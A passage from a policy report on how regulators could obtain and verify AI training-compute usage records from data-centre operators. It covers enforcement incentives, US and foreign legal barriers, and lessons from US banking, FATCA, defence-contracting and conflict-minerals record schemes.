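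Reuters has since reviewed Megaspeed's internal records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion. One entry lists a $1.52 billion order linked to Apex for 440 computing systems with Blackwell chips. A compute regulator would first request records much like these, but according to Business Today's *Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals with Alibaba unit, others*, they do not show who used the computing power or whether Chinese companies had remote access to it.

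A regulator could try to estimate capacity from the prices. The 440 systems cost about $3.45 million each, close to the $3.1 million that Indosat paid per rack. If they are also racks of 72 chips, the order was for 31,680 chips. But this estimate wouldn't show whether the chips arrived or how long they ran. The total is also hard to interpret because it includes deposits, loans and linked transactions. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) mentions about $300 million in cloud-services agreements between Megaspeed's subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia. Such agreements can be proper, but neither subsidiary has a reason to dispute the other's figures.

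Aivres appears in both cases. Asia Times, citing The New York Times, reports that the company exported at least $5.6 billion in technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. Without any foreign government's help, the US could have required this one company to collect customer and usage records, and that requirement would have covered a large amount of computing power.

### When a low figure suits everyone

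Even flawless contracts can fail if nobody who signed them wants to enforce them. Companies normally enforce a contract because they lose money when the other side breaks it. But a developer near the compute threshold gains if the operator leaves chips out of its log, so it has no reason to sue the operator or withhold the last 10% of the price. The reseller is also unlikely to enforce the contracts, because it wants to keep both companies' business.

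The model terms let the regulator enforce them itself, but it also needs evidence from people who want the chip count to be high, such as the operator's lenders. An operator that rented out 4,096 chips but reported 3,096 to the regulator would still want its bank to see the rent for all of them, because that income supports its loans. An auditor with access to both sets of figures would notice the difference. This check fails if the developer pays a flat fee for several services, or if it pays the rent for the unreported chips to another company in the operator's group.

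An operator may also prefer to lose the customer, especially if other customers are waiting for its chips. The chip supplier can put more pressure on the operator than one developer can, but the pressure only works if it depends on what the operator does. JPNN's *Nvidia Hentikan Pasokan Chip AI ke Asia Tenggara, Indonesia Kena Imbas* reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending servers with its AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, and that it was unclear whether the halt was temporary. An operator gains nothing by opening its logs if it will receive no new chips either way. A supplier would have more influence if it resumed deliveries to operators that disclosed their usage.

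An operator can also abandon a rental partway through. If it left after 40 of the 60 days, the developer would have the signed record for the first month but not for the next ten days, which would cover 983,040 chip-hours, or about 1.75 × 10^24 FLOP at 50% utilisation. Weekly records would halve the gap to five days.

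## Which secrecy, privacy and foreign laws stand in the way?

An operator may be willing to hand over its logs but have legal reasons not to, because the logs describe a customer's business and the laws of several countries may restrict who can see them. These restrictions matter much less for a count of chip-hours than for the customer's code and data, so a regulator can avoid many of them by asking only for the count.

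### What the records reveal about a customer

If a rival of the developer obtained the operator's log of the 60-day rental, it would learn how many H100s the developer had (4,096), when training started and roughly when it would end. From the going price of chips, it could estimate that the cluster cost about €11.8 million. The job labels would show how many days the developer spent on the main run and how many on discarded experiments.

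The total alone reveals much less. At six operations per parameter per token, 9 × 10^24 FLOP could mean a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, one with 50 billion trained on 30 trillion, or one with 200 billion trained on 7.5 trillion. A rival that knew how developers usually balance parameters and tokens could make a decent guess at both, but it would learn nothing about the developer's data or code.

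Heim and colleagues say that providers can estimate the type and amount of a customer's work from non-confidential information. Billing totals do seem non-confidential, but detailed logs seem less so, since a competitor might pay a lot to see them. A provider would need direct access to the customer's code and data to find out what data a model was trained on or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. The code and data are far more sensitive, because training data can include medical or financial records and anyone who copies the model's weights can use the model.

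Usage records can also contain personal data, such as the names of the engineers who started each job and the IP addresses they logged in from. The regulator rarely needs these details, since the duty rests on the company. The operator can remove them before sharing the log and keep them in a separate list in case an auditor has to trace a false entry.

### The US constitutional argument

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government. In *Compute Monitoring* (*Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, 2025), Lu examines whether a law requiring US cloud companies to report on their customers would violate the amendment.

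The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, so a company that looks through a customer's files for its own reasons does not breach it. But courts treat a company as a government agent if it searches mainly to help the government. The Supreme Court has set no clear test for this, and the appeals courts use different ones. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), the appeals court held that Google was not a government agent, because federal law required it to report images of child sexual abuse that it knew about but no law required it to look for them. Lu reads the 2024 US proposal on cloud customers the same way, because it covered training runs that a provider knew about and did not require scanning. A law that made providers inspect training data would be riskier, since they don't appear to do this now and would struggle to claim a business reason for it, whereas operators already count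 chip-hours for billing.

Even if the company is not a government agent, officials are not allowed to search further than it did. Courts disagree on whether officials may open a file that the company's software flagged but no employee had viewed. A provider whose software flags suspicious training runs might therefore need an employee to review them before officials do. But if the provider reviews them only to satisfy the government, it looks more like a government agent.

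The customer must also have a reasonable expectation of privacy. Lu argues that encrypting data supports that expectation, much as locking a briefcase does. Orin Kerr, a legal scholar, argued in 2001 that encryption is more like writing in a foreign language, which the amendment never protected. His critics reply that an outsider can learn a language but generally can't guess an encryption key. More recent Supreme Court decisions on mobile phones favour Lu's view, because the court considered how much phones reveal about their owners. But courts have not settled the question for encrypted data in the cloud, so her conclusion is partly a prediction.

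Usage metrics have much weaker protection. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. The Supreme Court applied this to dialled telephone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), and lower courts have extended it to IP addresses and the "to" and "from" lines of emails. Lu expects courts to treat a customer's usage logs and the amount of compute it bought the same way, but to keep protecting encrypted content. If she is right, nearly everything in the model terms would lack Fourth Amendment protection.

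A customer can also consent to a search, but courts disagree on whether accepting a company's terms of service is enough. One court held that a user of Microsoft's OneDrive storage had consented by accepting terms that let Microsoft examine his files. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), another court held that a provider's right to access emails did not remove the users' expectation of privacy. A third considered how clearly the terms described cooperation with the police. Lu finds that Amazon, Microsoft and Google leave customers in control of their data under their terms, and that none of them states there that it will monitor content for law enforcement. Accepting these terms may therefore not amount to consent.

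The model terms are better evidence of consent because they name the regulator and list the records. But if the law barred a developer from training without signing them, the developer could argue that it had no real choice.

Lu also considers the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. Courts usually let the government require companies to disclose plain commercial facts. She thinks the date and size of a training run would qualify, but a provider's opinion on whether a model could help hackers might not. She also argues that forcing a provider to write software that breaks its own encryption would probably be unconstitutional. This argument is weaker because it depends on treating such software as expression. Apple made a similar argument in 2016 against an order to help unlock an iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way and the court never decided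 the question.

### Foreign operators and customers that ask for their own records

Little of this applies to the running example, because the operator would be giving records to an EU regulator and no US official would be involved. Even if BIS wanted the records, a foreign operator with foreign customers would have a weak Fourth Amendment claim, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990) that the amendment did not cover a US search of a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. An American developer that rented chips abroad would have a better claim.

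The argument that collecting records amounts to a search is weaker still when a developer, as the customer, requests its own usage log. Nobody searches the developer, and the operator hands over only what it has already recorded. The developer could object to the law that makes it pass the log on, but a demand for chip-hours is narrow and easy to justify.

The operator's other tenants have a stronger complaint, because an audit of the whole building covers their use too and they have not agreed to it. The developer can waive its own confidentiality agreement with the operator, but not the other tenants' agreements. The operator could give the auditor each tenant's chip count under a code number, which is enough to compare the total with the inventory. But if the auditor suspected that a tenant was invented, it would need that tenant's name.

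### Laws against giving records to foreign authorities

If a US regulator ordered an operator in Ireland to hand over records containing personal data, the order would have legal force in the EU under Article 48 of the GDPR only "if based on an international agreement". According to the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025), Article 48 does not apply if a foreign authority asks a company in its own country for the data and that company asks its EU subsidiary. The same seems to hold when a developer asks its operator for data under a contract, though the Board discusses only parents and subsidiaries.

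The Irish operator would still need a legal basis for disclosing the data and a valid ground for sending it abroad, such as a Commission decision that the other country protects personal data adequately. The GDPR's exceptions for special situations mainly cover occasional transfers, so they would not suit monthly reports. The Board also holds that a company cannot rely on its "legitimate interest" to stockpile personal data for law enforcement when this is unrelated to its own business, so a five-year archive of engineers' logins could be a problem. But the GDPR covers only personal data, so an operator that removes the names and logins avoids most of these difficulties.

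China's Data Security Law of 2021 is harder to avoid because it covers data of every kind. Article 36 forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. If the operator's data centre were in China, sending the log to the European developer would not obviously break this rule, since the developer is neither kind of body. But the model terms also let the regulator, the EU's AI Office, demand records directly, which would need approval if the Office counts as a law-enforcement body. Sending the log through the developer might then need approval too, if the contract says the log is meant for the Office.

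Collecting information can create legal risk even before anyone sends it abroad. Under Decree 834, a Chinese decree of April 2026 on supply-chain security, anyone who breaks other Chinese rules while carrying out "investigations or other information collection activities" on supply chains in China may face consequences, according to White & Case's *China issues new supply chain security regulations*. The law firm expects the authorities to leave legitimate commercial checks alone. Sidley's *White Collar Defense and Investigations Update* (2026) distinguishes a neutral request about one transaction from an investigation of Chinese companies that mainly serves a foreign restriction. A developer's request for a record of its own chip-hours is clearly a neutral request, while an auditor's inspection of the whole data centre for a foreign regulator is closer to such an investigation.

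Auditors have reason to be careful. In August 2026, China put a US compliance-testing company on its countermeasures list and said it would suspend some factory inspections by US certification bodies, according to *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

### Laws against complying with foreign measures

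Other laws forbid companies to obey certain foreign rules. On 2 May 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce told companies not to "recognize, enforce, and comply with" US sanctions on five Chinese firms over alleged dealings in Iranian oil (Global Times' *MOFCOM issues a ban*). *China orders non-compliance with US sanctions on 5 firms* (Yilmaz, 2026) reports that this was the ministry's first use of its blocking rules. The order covers only those sanctions, so it would not apply to a usage record.

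A second decree of April 2026, Decree 835, could cover usage records. It lets the Ministry of Justice identify a foreign measure as unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction. Once it does, nobody may "implement or assist in implementing" the measure, according to Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026). Chinese citizens, Chinese organisations and the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies can apply for a waiver. Any Chinese person or company harmed by a violation can sue. The government can also put foreign companies on a "Malicious Entity List", which may lead to fines, frozen assets or a ban on trade.

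The decree does not prohibit the disclosure unless the ministry identifies the EU's compute rules as such a measure. If it did, a private contract would probably not protect the operator. The word "assist" is broad enough to cover signing monthly records so that the developer can satisfy the AI Office.

The ministry made its first determination on 15 May, against a European Commission investigation. The Commission suspects Nuctech, a partly state-owned Chinese maker of security scanners, of receiving subsidies that distorted competition in the EU. *New rules on supply chain security and measures to counter extraterritorial jurisdiction* (Roberts, Zhang and Ke, 2026) warns that other EU demands for data held in China could also bring countermeasures if they lack a genuine connection to the EU. If the EU demanded data on compute use, it could point out that the developer sells its model in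 the EU, but the Chinese ministry would decide whether that was enough.

The US Remote Access Rule is a more obvious target. China's Foreign Ministry called it "long-arm jurisdiction" (Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*), and the Ministry of Commerce threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. No formal determination appears to have followed. If one did, a Malaysian operator with Chinese tenants could lose its next chip shipment if it refused to tell its supplier who those tenants were, but China could accuse it of helping to implement the US rule if it answered.

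Dropping a Chinese customer is probably riskier than reporting its chip-hours. Debevoise thinks Decree 834 could justify retaliation against companies that refuse to sell to Chinese firms because of foreign export controls, and advises companies to revise termination clauses that mention foreign sanctions. Contracts that require the same usage records from every tenant, whatever its nationality, would be easier to defend. The model clause on conflicting laws already avoids naming any country or sanction.

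It is hard to say how often China will use these powers. Debevoise wrote on 30 April that China had used its earlier countermeasures relatively rarely, but the order on Iranian oil and the Nuctech determination both came in the following 15 days.

### Ways to disclose less

Lu recommends that governments ask only for objectively defined usage and transaction data, but accepts that compute rules become less useful as regulators receive less. They could receive the results of the 60-day rental in several forms:

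| Method | What the regulator receives |
|---|---|
| Totals only | "5,898,240 chip-hours at 50% utilisation, or 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP" |
| Yes-or-no answer | "Above 10^25 FLOP" |
| Auditor's conclusion | "The developer's reported figure is correct to within 5%" |
| Sealed records | An encrypted file that the regulator can't yet read |
| Confidential computing | A figure or an answer that carries the chips' digital signature |

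A regulator that receives only totals can add several rentals together and compare the sum with the developer's own estimate, but it cannot check how the operator arrived at each total. If the operator left out 1,000 chips, the regulator would have no serial numbers or daily records that could reveal the omission.

A yes-or-no answer hides even the size of the run, but the regulator can't add such answers together. If the developer split its training equally among three providers, each would truthfully answer "no" for its 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, although the total is above the threshold. Ranges only partly solve this. If each provider reported "between 3 and 4 × 10^24", the total could be anywhere from 9 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25. A yes-or-no answer may also become useless if the Commission changes the threshold. The regulator could ask again with different thresholds, but ten well-chosen questions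 would narrow the figure to about a thousandth of the original range, leaving little secret.

An auditor can see everything and report only a conclusion. If the auditor works in the operator's country, the logs never have to leave it. But a regulator that receives only the conclusion cannot check the auditor's judgement. In a case as close as the running example, if the auditor has to estimate utilisation, that estimate may determine whether the model is above the threshold. The auditor's report should therefore state the main assumptions. The auditor's independence also matters more than when the regulator can read the logs itself.

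An operator could postpone disclosure by sealing its records. Each month it would encrypt its full log, deposit the file with an independent custodian and send the regulator a hash, a short code calculated from the file. If anyone later changed the file, its hash would no longer match. A second custodian would hold the key and release it only if the regulator showed grounds for suspicion. Until then, the regulator could not check whether the log was complete or even whether the file contained a log. Because the operator could seal a false record, the grounds for suspicion would have to come from elsewhere, such as a power bill or a member of staff. By the time someone opened the file, the chips might be gone. Opening a few files at random would help, but the operator's home law might forbid the disclosure. In China, even depositing the file abroad could be a problem.

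Confidential computing protects data while chips are working on it, by processing it in an isolated part of the hardware that the operator can't look into. Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and in transit, but a chip normally has to decrypt data before using it. Lu notes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer confidential computing. These services make it harder for an operator to find out what a customer is doing, but the operator can still count the chips the customer uses and the hours they run.

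Developers could also use the technology to prove facts about their computing work to a regulator. A program inside the protected hardware would count the operations, and the chips would sign the result without revealing the code or data. Heim and colleagues think this approach could eventually prove details such as the type of training data, but say this needs more research. The regulator could not inspect the work itself, so it would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever wrote the counting program.

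The regulator would also see none of the work that the developer ran outside the protected hardware. Suppose the signed reports covered 5 million chip-hours and came to 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the operator had billed for 5.9 million. At the same utilisation, the missing 0.9 million chip-hours would add 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to take the model over the threshold. The regulator would discover the gap only if it also had the operator's ordinary count of chip-hours.

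## What happened when other fields used intermediaries to reach records?

The United States has run schemes in banking, tax, defence contracting and minerals to get records from companies it could not easily compel. These schemes rely on a company within the government's reach to put pressure on the company that holds the records, or to pass duties on to it. No compute scheme of this kind has run long enough to produce results, so these four offer the best available evidence of how one might work.

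### Foreign banks and their dollar accounts

A foreign bank that wants to make payments in dollars usually keeps an account at a U.S. bank, called a correspondent account. Since 2001, section 5318(k) of title 31 of the U.S. Code has let the Treasury Secretary or the Attorney General subpoena the foreign bank for records related to that account, including records it keeps outside the United States.

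The obligations fall on the US bank, which must keep on file the name of a US resident who will accept subpoenas for the foreign bank. If the foreign bank doesn't comply, the government can notify the US bank, which must then close the account within ten business days. A US bank that fails to do so can owe up to $25,000 a day, according to guidance from the Federal Reserve. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of a manual for US bank examiners, adds that nobody can sue a US bank for closing an account under these rules. The US bank's job is simple because it doesn't have to obtain the foreign bank's records or judge whether they are complete.

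The best-known test of this power came from an investigation into how North Korea paid for its nuclear weapons programme. Prosecutors believed that a Chinese company was a front for a North Korean state-owned entity and had moved dollars through the US accounts of three Chinese banks. In December 2017, they demanded the banks' records on the company from 2012 to 2017. Two of the banks had US branches and received ordinary grand-jury subpoenas. The third had none, so the Attorney General used section 5318(k). One of the prosecutors later said that before 2001 there had been "no way" to get records from such a bank, according to ACAMS's *US Prosecutors Deploy Extraterritorial Measures Against North Korean Sanctions Evasion*.

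The banks replied that Chinese law allowed them to release the records only through a legal-assistance agreement, under which each government asks the other for evidence. The prosecutors refused to use it. Judge Tatel's opinion for the appeals court, *In re Sealed Case* (2019), recounts their reasons. Over the previous decade, the United States had made 50 requests to China for bank records and received nothing for 35 of them. It considered most of the other 15 responses inadequate or late. These figures come from one side of the case, but they are a rare measure of how well asking a host government for records works.

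In March 2019, a lower court ordered the banks to comply, and none did. In April, Judge Howell held all three in contempt in *In re Grand Jury Investigation of Possible Violations* (2019) and fined each $50,000 a day, but suspended the fines while the banks appealed.

The third bank argued on appeal that the statute covered only transactions that had passed through its US account. The court disagreed. The evidence suggested that the Chinese company existed only to obtain dollars for North Korea, so the court held that all the company's banking was "related to" the account. But Tatel stressed that the government could not demand whatever documents it liked from any bank with a US account.

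Chinese law did not excuse the banks from handing over the records either. The US government conceded that doing so would break at least the Chinese law on legal assistance. But the courts gave more weight to US national security, and the lower court doubted that China would severely punish banks that it largely owned. In an earlier case, Saudi Arabia's banking regulator forbade a bank to answer a section 5318(k) subpoena and wanted the United States to send a formal request through the courts instead, according to a court paper that the Federal Judicial Center reproduces.

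The appeals court upheld the contempt ruling, and the fines were due to start within days of the decision's release in August 2019, according to BloombergQuint's *Chinese Banks Probed Over Aid to North Korea's Nuclear Arms*. By then, 20 months after the subpoenas, the government had won in two courts but still did not have the records. It is unclear whether the banks ever handed them over.

The size of the penalties may help explain the delay. A fine of $50,000 a day comes to $18.25 million a year, which a bank with billions of dollars can afford. Losing its dollar account would hurt the bank far more, but a government may hesitate to impose that penalty. South China Morning Post's *US judge holds three Chinese banks in contempt for refusing to comply* warned that cutting large Chinese banks off from dollar transactions could disrupt the world economy.

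Congress strengthened the power at the end of 2020. The Justice Department had asked in 2016 for access to records beyond those related to the US account, and under the new law it can demand records of any account at the foreign bank, anywhere in the world, according to Pryor Cashman's *You Got Served*. Clifford Chance's *Enhanced U.S. Subpoena Authority Over Foreign Banks With U.S. Correspondent Accounts* (2021) adds that a court may no longer cancel a subpoena on the "sole basis" that complying would conflict with foreign secrecy law, and that the foreign bank itself can now owe up to $50,000 a day, with additional penalties after 60 days. The law also seems to make delay riskier. A foreign bank could previously protect its account by starting a court challenge, but FFIEC notes that the statute's wording changed from "initiates" to "prevail in", so the bank now has to win.

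The government does not appear to publish the number of these subpoenas or of the records they produce. Many banks may comply quietly because they fear losing their accounts, and only those that refuse appear in published opinions.

The most important difference for compute is that the pressure doesn't last as long. A bank needs its dollar account every day, so the threat of closing it is always there, but a chip supplier has less power over an operator once it has delivered the chips.

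### Tax reports from foreign institutions

Under the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) of 2010, foreign banks, brokers and funds provide routine reports instead of records for a particular investigation. They register with the US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), and report accounts that belong to US taxpayers and hold more than $50,000 at the end of the year. If an institution does not take part, US companies must withhold 30% of certain payments to it, such as dividends.

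The obligation falls on the US payer, which, as with correspondent accounts, never handles the records. But the penalty is much easier to use, because the payer can apply it to every payment without a court order or ending the relationship, and the government doesn't have to risk a financial crisis.

Participation has been high. TIGTA's *The IRS Has Not Successfully Addressed the Highest Balance Foreign Account Tax* (2026), a report by the Treasury's inspector for tax administration, counts 94,517 institutions that filed reports for 2019 and 120,007 for 2023, down from a peak of 123,338 in 2022. US payers also withheld more than $4 billion from institutions outside the scheme between 2014 and 2022. The penalty has therefore been applied, but some institutions chose to pay it rather than join, or incurred it before they could register.

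Intergovernmental agreements contributed to these numbers along with the 30% withholding. Many countries' privacy or bank-secrecy laws would have stopped institutions from reporting their customers to a foreign tax office, and the United States used the agreements to deal with this. Under a "Model 1" agreement, institutions report to their own tax authority, which passes the data to the IRS. Under a "Model 2" agreement, they report directly to the IRS and their government removes the legal obstacles. An institution that follows its country's agreement avoids the withholding. Model 1 adds the national tax authority to the chain, but that authority can compel every institution in its territory to report, and its role makes the disclosure lawful. A compute regulator could seek a similar agreement with a country such as Malaysia, which already plans to collect data from its operators.

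The reports proved much less useful than the number of filers suggests. TIGTA's 2018 audit, *Despite Spending Nearly $380 Million*, found that the reports often lacked valid taxpayer identification numbers, the nine-digit codes the IRS uses to match a report to a person. As a result, the IRS tried and failed to match the institutions' reports with taxpayers' own data. The audit also recommended that the IRS follow up on files its system had rejected, which suggests that some institutions filed unusable reports and heard nothing more.

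Eight years later, the data had improved enough for the IRS to use, but not enough to trust. TIGTA examined an IRS campaign to find people with very large foreign accounts who had not declared them, using data for 2019 to 2021:

| Step in the campaign | Taxpayers |
|---|---|
| Flagged by the IRS's filters | 1,609 |
| Dropped because of data problems, such as invalid identification numbers | 447 |
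| Found to have reported the account on another form | 757 |
| Apparently in breach | 405 |
| Examined | 12 |

The IRS had to discard 28% of its leads because of bad data, and nearly half were false alarms. The account balances of the remaining 405 taxpayers totaled about $6.2 trillion, but three taxpayers accounted for nearly $6 trillion. TIGTA left those three out when it calculated averages. No individual is nearly that rich, so the figures were probably reporting errors, such as a balance in the wrong currency.

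Even good leads rarely resulted in action. The IRS blamed limited resources and competing priorities for the small number of examinations. Five of the 12 taxpayers it examined owed a total of $39.7 million in additional tax. It sent letters to another 241, and 34 of them filed corrected returns with nearly $1.4 million in extra tax. None of the 241 received the $10,000 fine for failing to declare an account.

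The IRS had spent almost $683 million on FATCA by 2024. It regards FATCA as a source of data rather than a compliance programme, and says that other parts of the agency use the reports, but it could not give TIGTA figures to support this. The campaign's results therefore don't measure the law's whole effect. Many taxpayers may also have declared their accounts because they expected their banks to report them, but nobody has measured how many.

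FATCA is the closest of the four schemes to what a compute regulator needs, because it collects regular figures from foreign companies and compares them with what the customer has declared. The main difference is that a bank already knows the figure the IRS wants, whereas an operator often doesn't know the utilisation. A compute regulator would also need its own version of the taxpayer number.

A compute regulator could avoid some of the IRS's trouble by treating an incomplete report as a missing one. For instance, if the operator's file had no chip model or developer code, the regulator's system could reject it at once, in time for the developer to withhold payment.

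### Defence contractors and their cloud providers

The US Defense Department imposes requirements on outside cloud providers through its contractors. Under clause 252.204-7012 of its procurement rules, known as DFARS, a contractor that stores sensitive defence information with a cloud provider must "require and ensure" that the provider meets security standards equivalent to a government baseline for cloud services. The provider must also report cyber incidents, preserve affected data, and give the department access to the information and equipment it needs for forensic analysis. The clause therefore covers records as well as security, although the department needs most of those records only after an attack.

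The terms bind the contractor, and the cloud provider may have no direct contract with the government. If the provider refuses the terms, the contractor has to find another provider or risk losing its defence work. A contractor that bills the government while knowingly breaking such terms may violate the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses plus penalties.

The settlement with MORSECORP, a Massachusetts company that works for the Army and the Air Force, involved a third-party host. According to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* (2025), the company admitted that it used an outside firm to host its email from January 2018 to September 2022 without requiring and ensuring that the firm met the security baseline and the duties on incidents and data. JD Supra's *Cybersecurity Enforcement* links these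 failures to paragraphs (c) to (g) of the DFARS clause.

The chain in this case had a single link, and it failed because the contractor, MORSECORP, did not pass the duty on to its email firm. Nothing in the admitted facts suggests that the email firm refused the duty, or that anyone asked it to accept one. The same would happen in the running example if the reseller signed an ordinary lease with the operator. The government took more than four years to act on the omission, and MORSECORP, not the email firm, paid the penalty.

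MORSECORP's other admissions concern self-declared compliance. Defence contractors had to score their own security on a scale from −203 to 110. In January 2021, the company gave itself 104. In July 2022, a consultant it had hired said the correct score was −142. The company did not correct the official record until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) calls this the first settlement over a contractor's failure to update its score after an outside assessment.

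One company's score is not enough to estimate how often contractors exaggerate, and the settlement figures add little. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ's Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025) counts nine such settlements since the Justice Department announced its cyber-fraud initiative in 2021, the two largest for $11 million each. There may be so few because most contractors comply or because the government rarely finds those that don't.

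According to Foley's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement*, MORSECORP's head of security, Kevin Berich, brought the case against the company. The False Claims Act lets private people sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money, and he received $851,000, or 18.5% of the settlement. If the EU paid the same share of a €15 million fine to an engineer who revealed false usage records, the reward would be about €2.8 million. That might persuade someone at the operator or the developer to speak up, although a large reward could also attract weak claims.

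The Defense Department has begun to replace some self-assessments with outside certification under its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification programme, which started to appear in new contracts in November 2025. Some contractors may still assess themselves, while others need a certificate from an accredited private firm. The original schedule extended the certificate requirement to many more contracts from November 2026. The contractor hires and pays the firm, so the programme has the same weakness as other audits in which the client chooses the auditor. The programme is too new to show whether the certificates are more accurate than the self-assessed scores they replace.

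A compute regulator would lack the Defense Department's greatest advantage, which is that the department pays for the work. It can refuse to award a contract or claim its money back. The EU buys nothing from the developer in the running example, so it would have to rely on fines and limits on access to its market.

### Minerals and their many suppliers

The Democratic Republic of the Congo and its neighbours produce tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, and armed groups there have made money from the trade. In response, a 2010 US law led the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, to require listed companies to report on these metals if their products need them. A company first makes a reasonable inquiry into the metals' country of origin. If it has reason to believe they may have come from the region rather than from recycled material, it must investigate their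 source and every company that handled them.

The SEC's rule binds listed companies, but the records they need belong to smelters, traders and mines, which may be separated from them by many other firms. *Conflict Minerals* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, cites an industry estimate that a company may deal with about 1,000 suppliers across many tiers. Most of those suppliers have no duty under the rule, so one that ignores a questionnaire risks losing a customer but not a fine from a regulator.

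GAO drew a random sample of 100 of the 1,017 reports that companies filed in 2023, so its estimates have a margin of error of up to ten percentage points. After the first inquiry, 63% of companies had reached a preliminary view on origin, including those that concluded only that their metals "may" have come from the region. About 94% of all companies then investigated further. Of those, 62% could not determine whether their metals came from the region, 33% said they may have, and the rest gave no clear answer. Only 15% could say whether the metals had benefited armed groups, and all of those companies said the metals had not.

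The results have not improved steadily with practice. GAO (2016) found that 67% of the companies that investigated in 2015 could not confirm the source. The share was 44% in GAO's report on the 2020 filings and 53% in its figures for 2022, then rose to 62% in 2023. The last rise could be chance, given the margin of error, but most companies still could not confirm the source after almost a decade of filing.

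The questionnaires explain part of the problem. Among companies that surveyed their suppliers, 42% reported that some had not replied. Across all companies, 43% mentioned incomplete or inaccurate answers. Some suppliers listed the metals in everything they made, including products that the customer had never bought. Even careful suppliers could leave a company without a result. If a product had 50 suppliers and each independently gave a complete answer 95% of the time, the company would receive a full set only about 8% of the time:

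0.95^50 ≈ 0.08

Such a chain has many parties at each tier as well as many tiers. The developer in the running example needs complete records from only one reseller and one operator, so it is much more likely to get them.

Industry partly solved the problem by auditing smelters. The world has relatively few of them, and most of these metals have to pass through one, so GAO calls them a "choke point". About 79% of companies used data from programmes that audit smelters and refiners. But some smelters have left these programmes, arguing that the SEC's rule does not apply to many of their customers. Smelters also treat their sources as commercial secrets, so some audit programmes publish only a combined list of countries for all their members. A company can't use that list to find out where its own metal came from.

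Only seven of the 1,017 companies filed an independent audit of their reports. SEC staff guidance from 2014 requires an audit only if a company labels its products "DRC conflict free", and no company in GAO's sample did. Some companies have read further guidance from 2017 to mean that the SEC won't enforce the rule at all. Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026) confirms that companies still have to file but that the relief from enforcement on parts of the investigation remains in effect. According to Kavanagh, in *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says*, the law does not punish a company for discovering that its metals financed a conflict, and only requires the company to report it.

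GAO also found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence in the eastern Congo, though the SEC disputed some of GAO's methods. The policy was more at fault than the record-keeping. Armed groups could turn to gold, which is easier to smuggle and harder to trace, and better reports from American manufacturers would not have stopped them.

The main difference between metal and compute is that smelters melt ore from several mines together, after which nobody can tell which mine the tin in a phone came from. An auditor who doubts a supplier's questionnaire may therefore have nothing left to inspect. A chip keeps its serial number, so an auditor who doubts a compute operator's log can still inspect the chips.

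### Length, penalties and checks compared

| | Foreign banks | Tax | Defence contracting | Minerals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound party | US bank | US payer | Contractor | Listed company |
| Record holder | Foreign bank | Foreign institution | Cloud provider | Smelters, traders and mines |
| Links between them | One | Usually few | One, or more with subcontractors | Many |
| Penalty for the record holder if it refuses | Loss of its dollar account, and daily fines | 30% of certain US payments | Loss of the customer | Possible loss of the customer |
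| Independent check | Records at the US bank | The taxpayer's own return | Self-assessment, with outside certificates since 2025 | Smelter audits, but few audits of company reports |
| Known result | Two court victories, no records after 20 months | About 120,000 filers, but unreliable data | Nine settlements by March 2025 | 62% of investigations could not determine origin |

Answers were hardest to find in the scheme with the longest chains, as one would expect if records can be lost at every link. But a short chain did not guarantee success. MORSECORP failed to bind a provider it dealt with directly, and the three Chinese banks resisted a government that could threaten their US accounts.

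The severity of a penalty also seems to matter less than whether the government can use it routinely. US payers withheld billions of dollars under FATCA, and prosecutors in the Chinese case asked the court for daily fines. A compute regulator faces a similar choice. Stopping all chip deliveries to an operator resembles closing a bank's account, while holding back 10% of the rent, as in the model terms, is closer to FATCA's tax on payments.

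FATCA also shows the limits of such a penalty. It gave institutions a strong reason to file but a much weaker one to file correctly, and the IRS did little with the mistakes it found. In each scheme, the evidence that could expose a false or incomplete record came from another source: the US bank's copies of dollar transfers, the taxpayer's return, the consultant's score or the smelter's audit. The power bill and the supplier's delivery list could provide such evidence for compute, but only if the regulator had the staff to use them.

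These comparisons are suggestive at most, because four cases cannot separate the effects of chain length, penalty and checking. Even if each factor had only two levels, there would be eight combinations, and four schemes can cover at most half of them. The minerals rule has long chains, a weak penalty and few checks, so any of these could explain its poor results, and a short chain with weak enforcement might have done just as badly.

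The results are also hard to compare. The figure for minerals is an estimate for all the companies that filed, while the evidence on banks comes from one dispute that was unusual enough to reach an appeals court. Banks that send their records to the US government without a dispute do not appear in the case law. None of the schemes has a good comparison group, such as similar taxpayers whose banks did not have to report, so nobody can say how many records would have arrived without the scheme.

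All four schemes are American, and three of them rely on advantages that few other governments have: the dollar, the size of US financial markets and the Defense Department's budget. The leverage of an EU rule over AI developers would depend on how much they wanted to sell in Europe, and foreign institutions' response to a 30% tax on their American income is little evidence of that.
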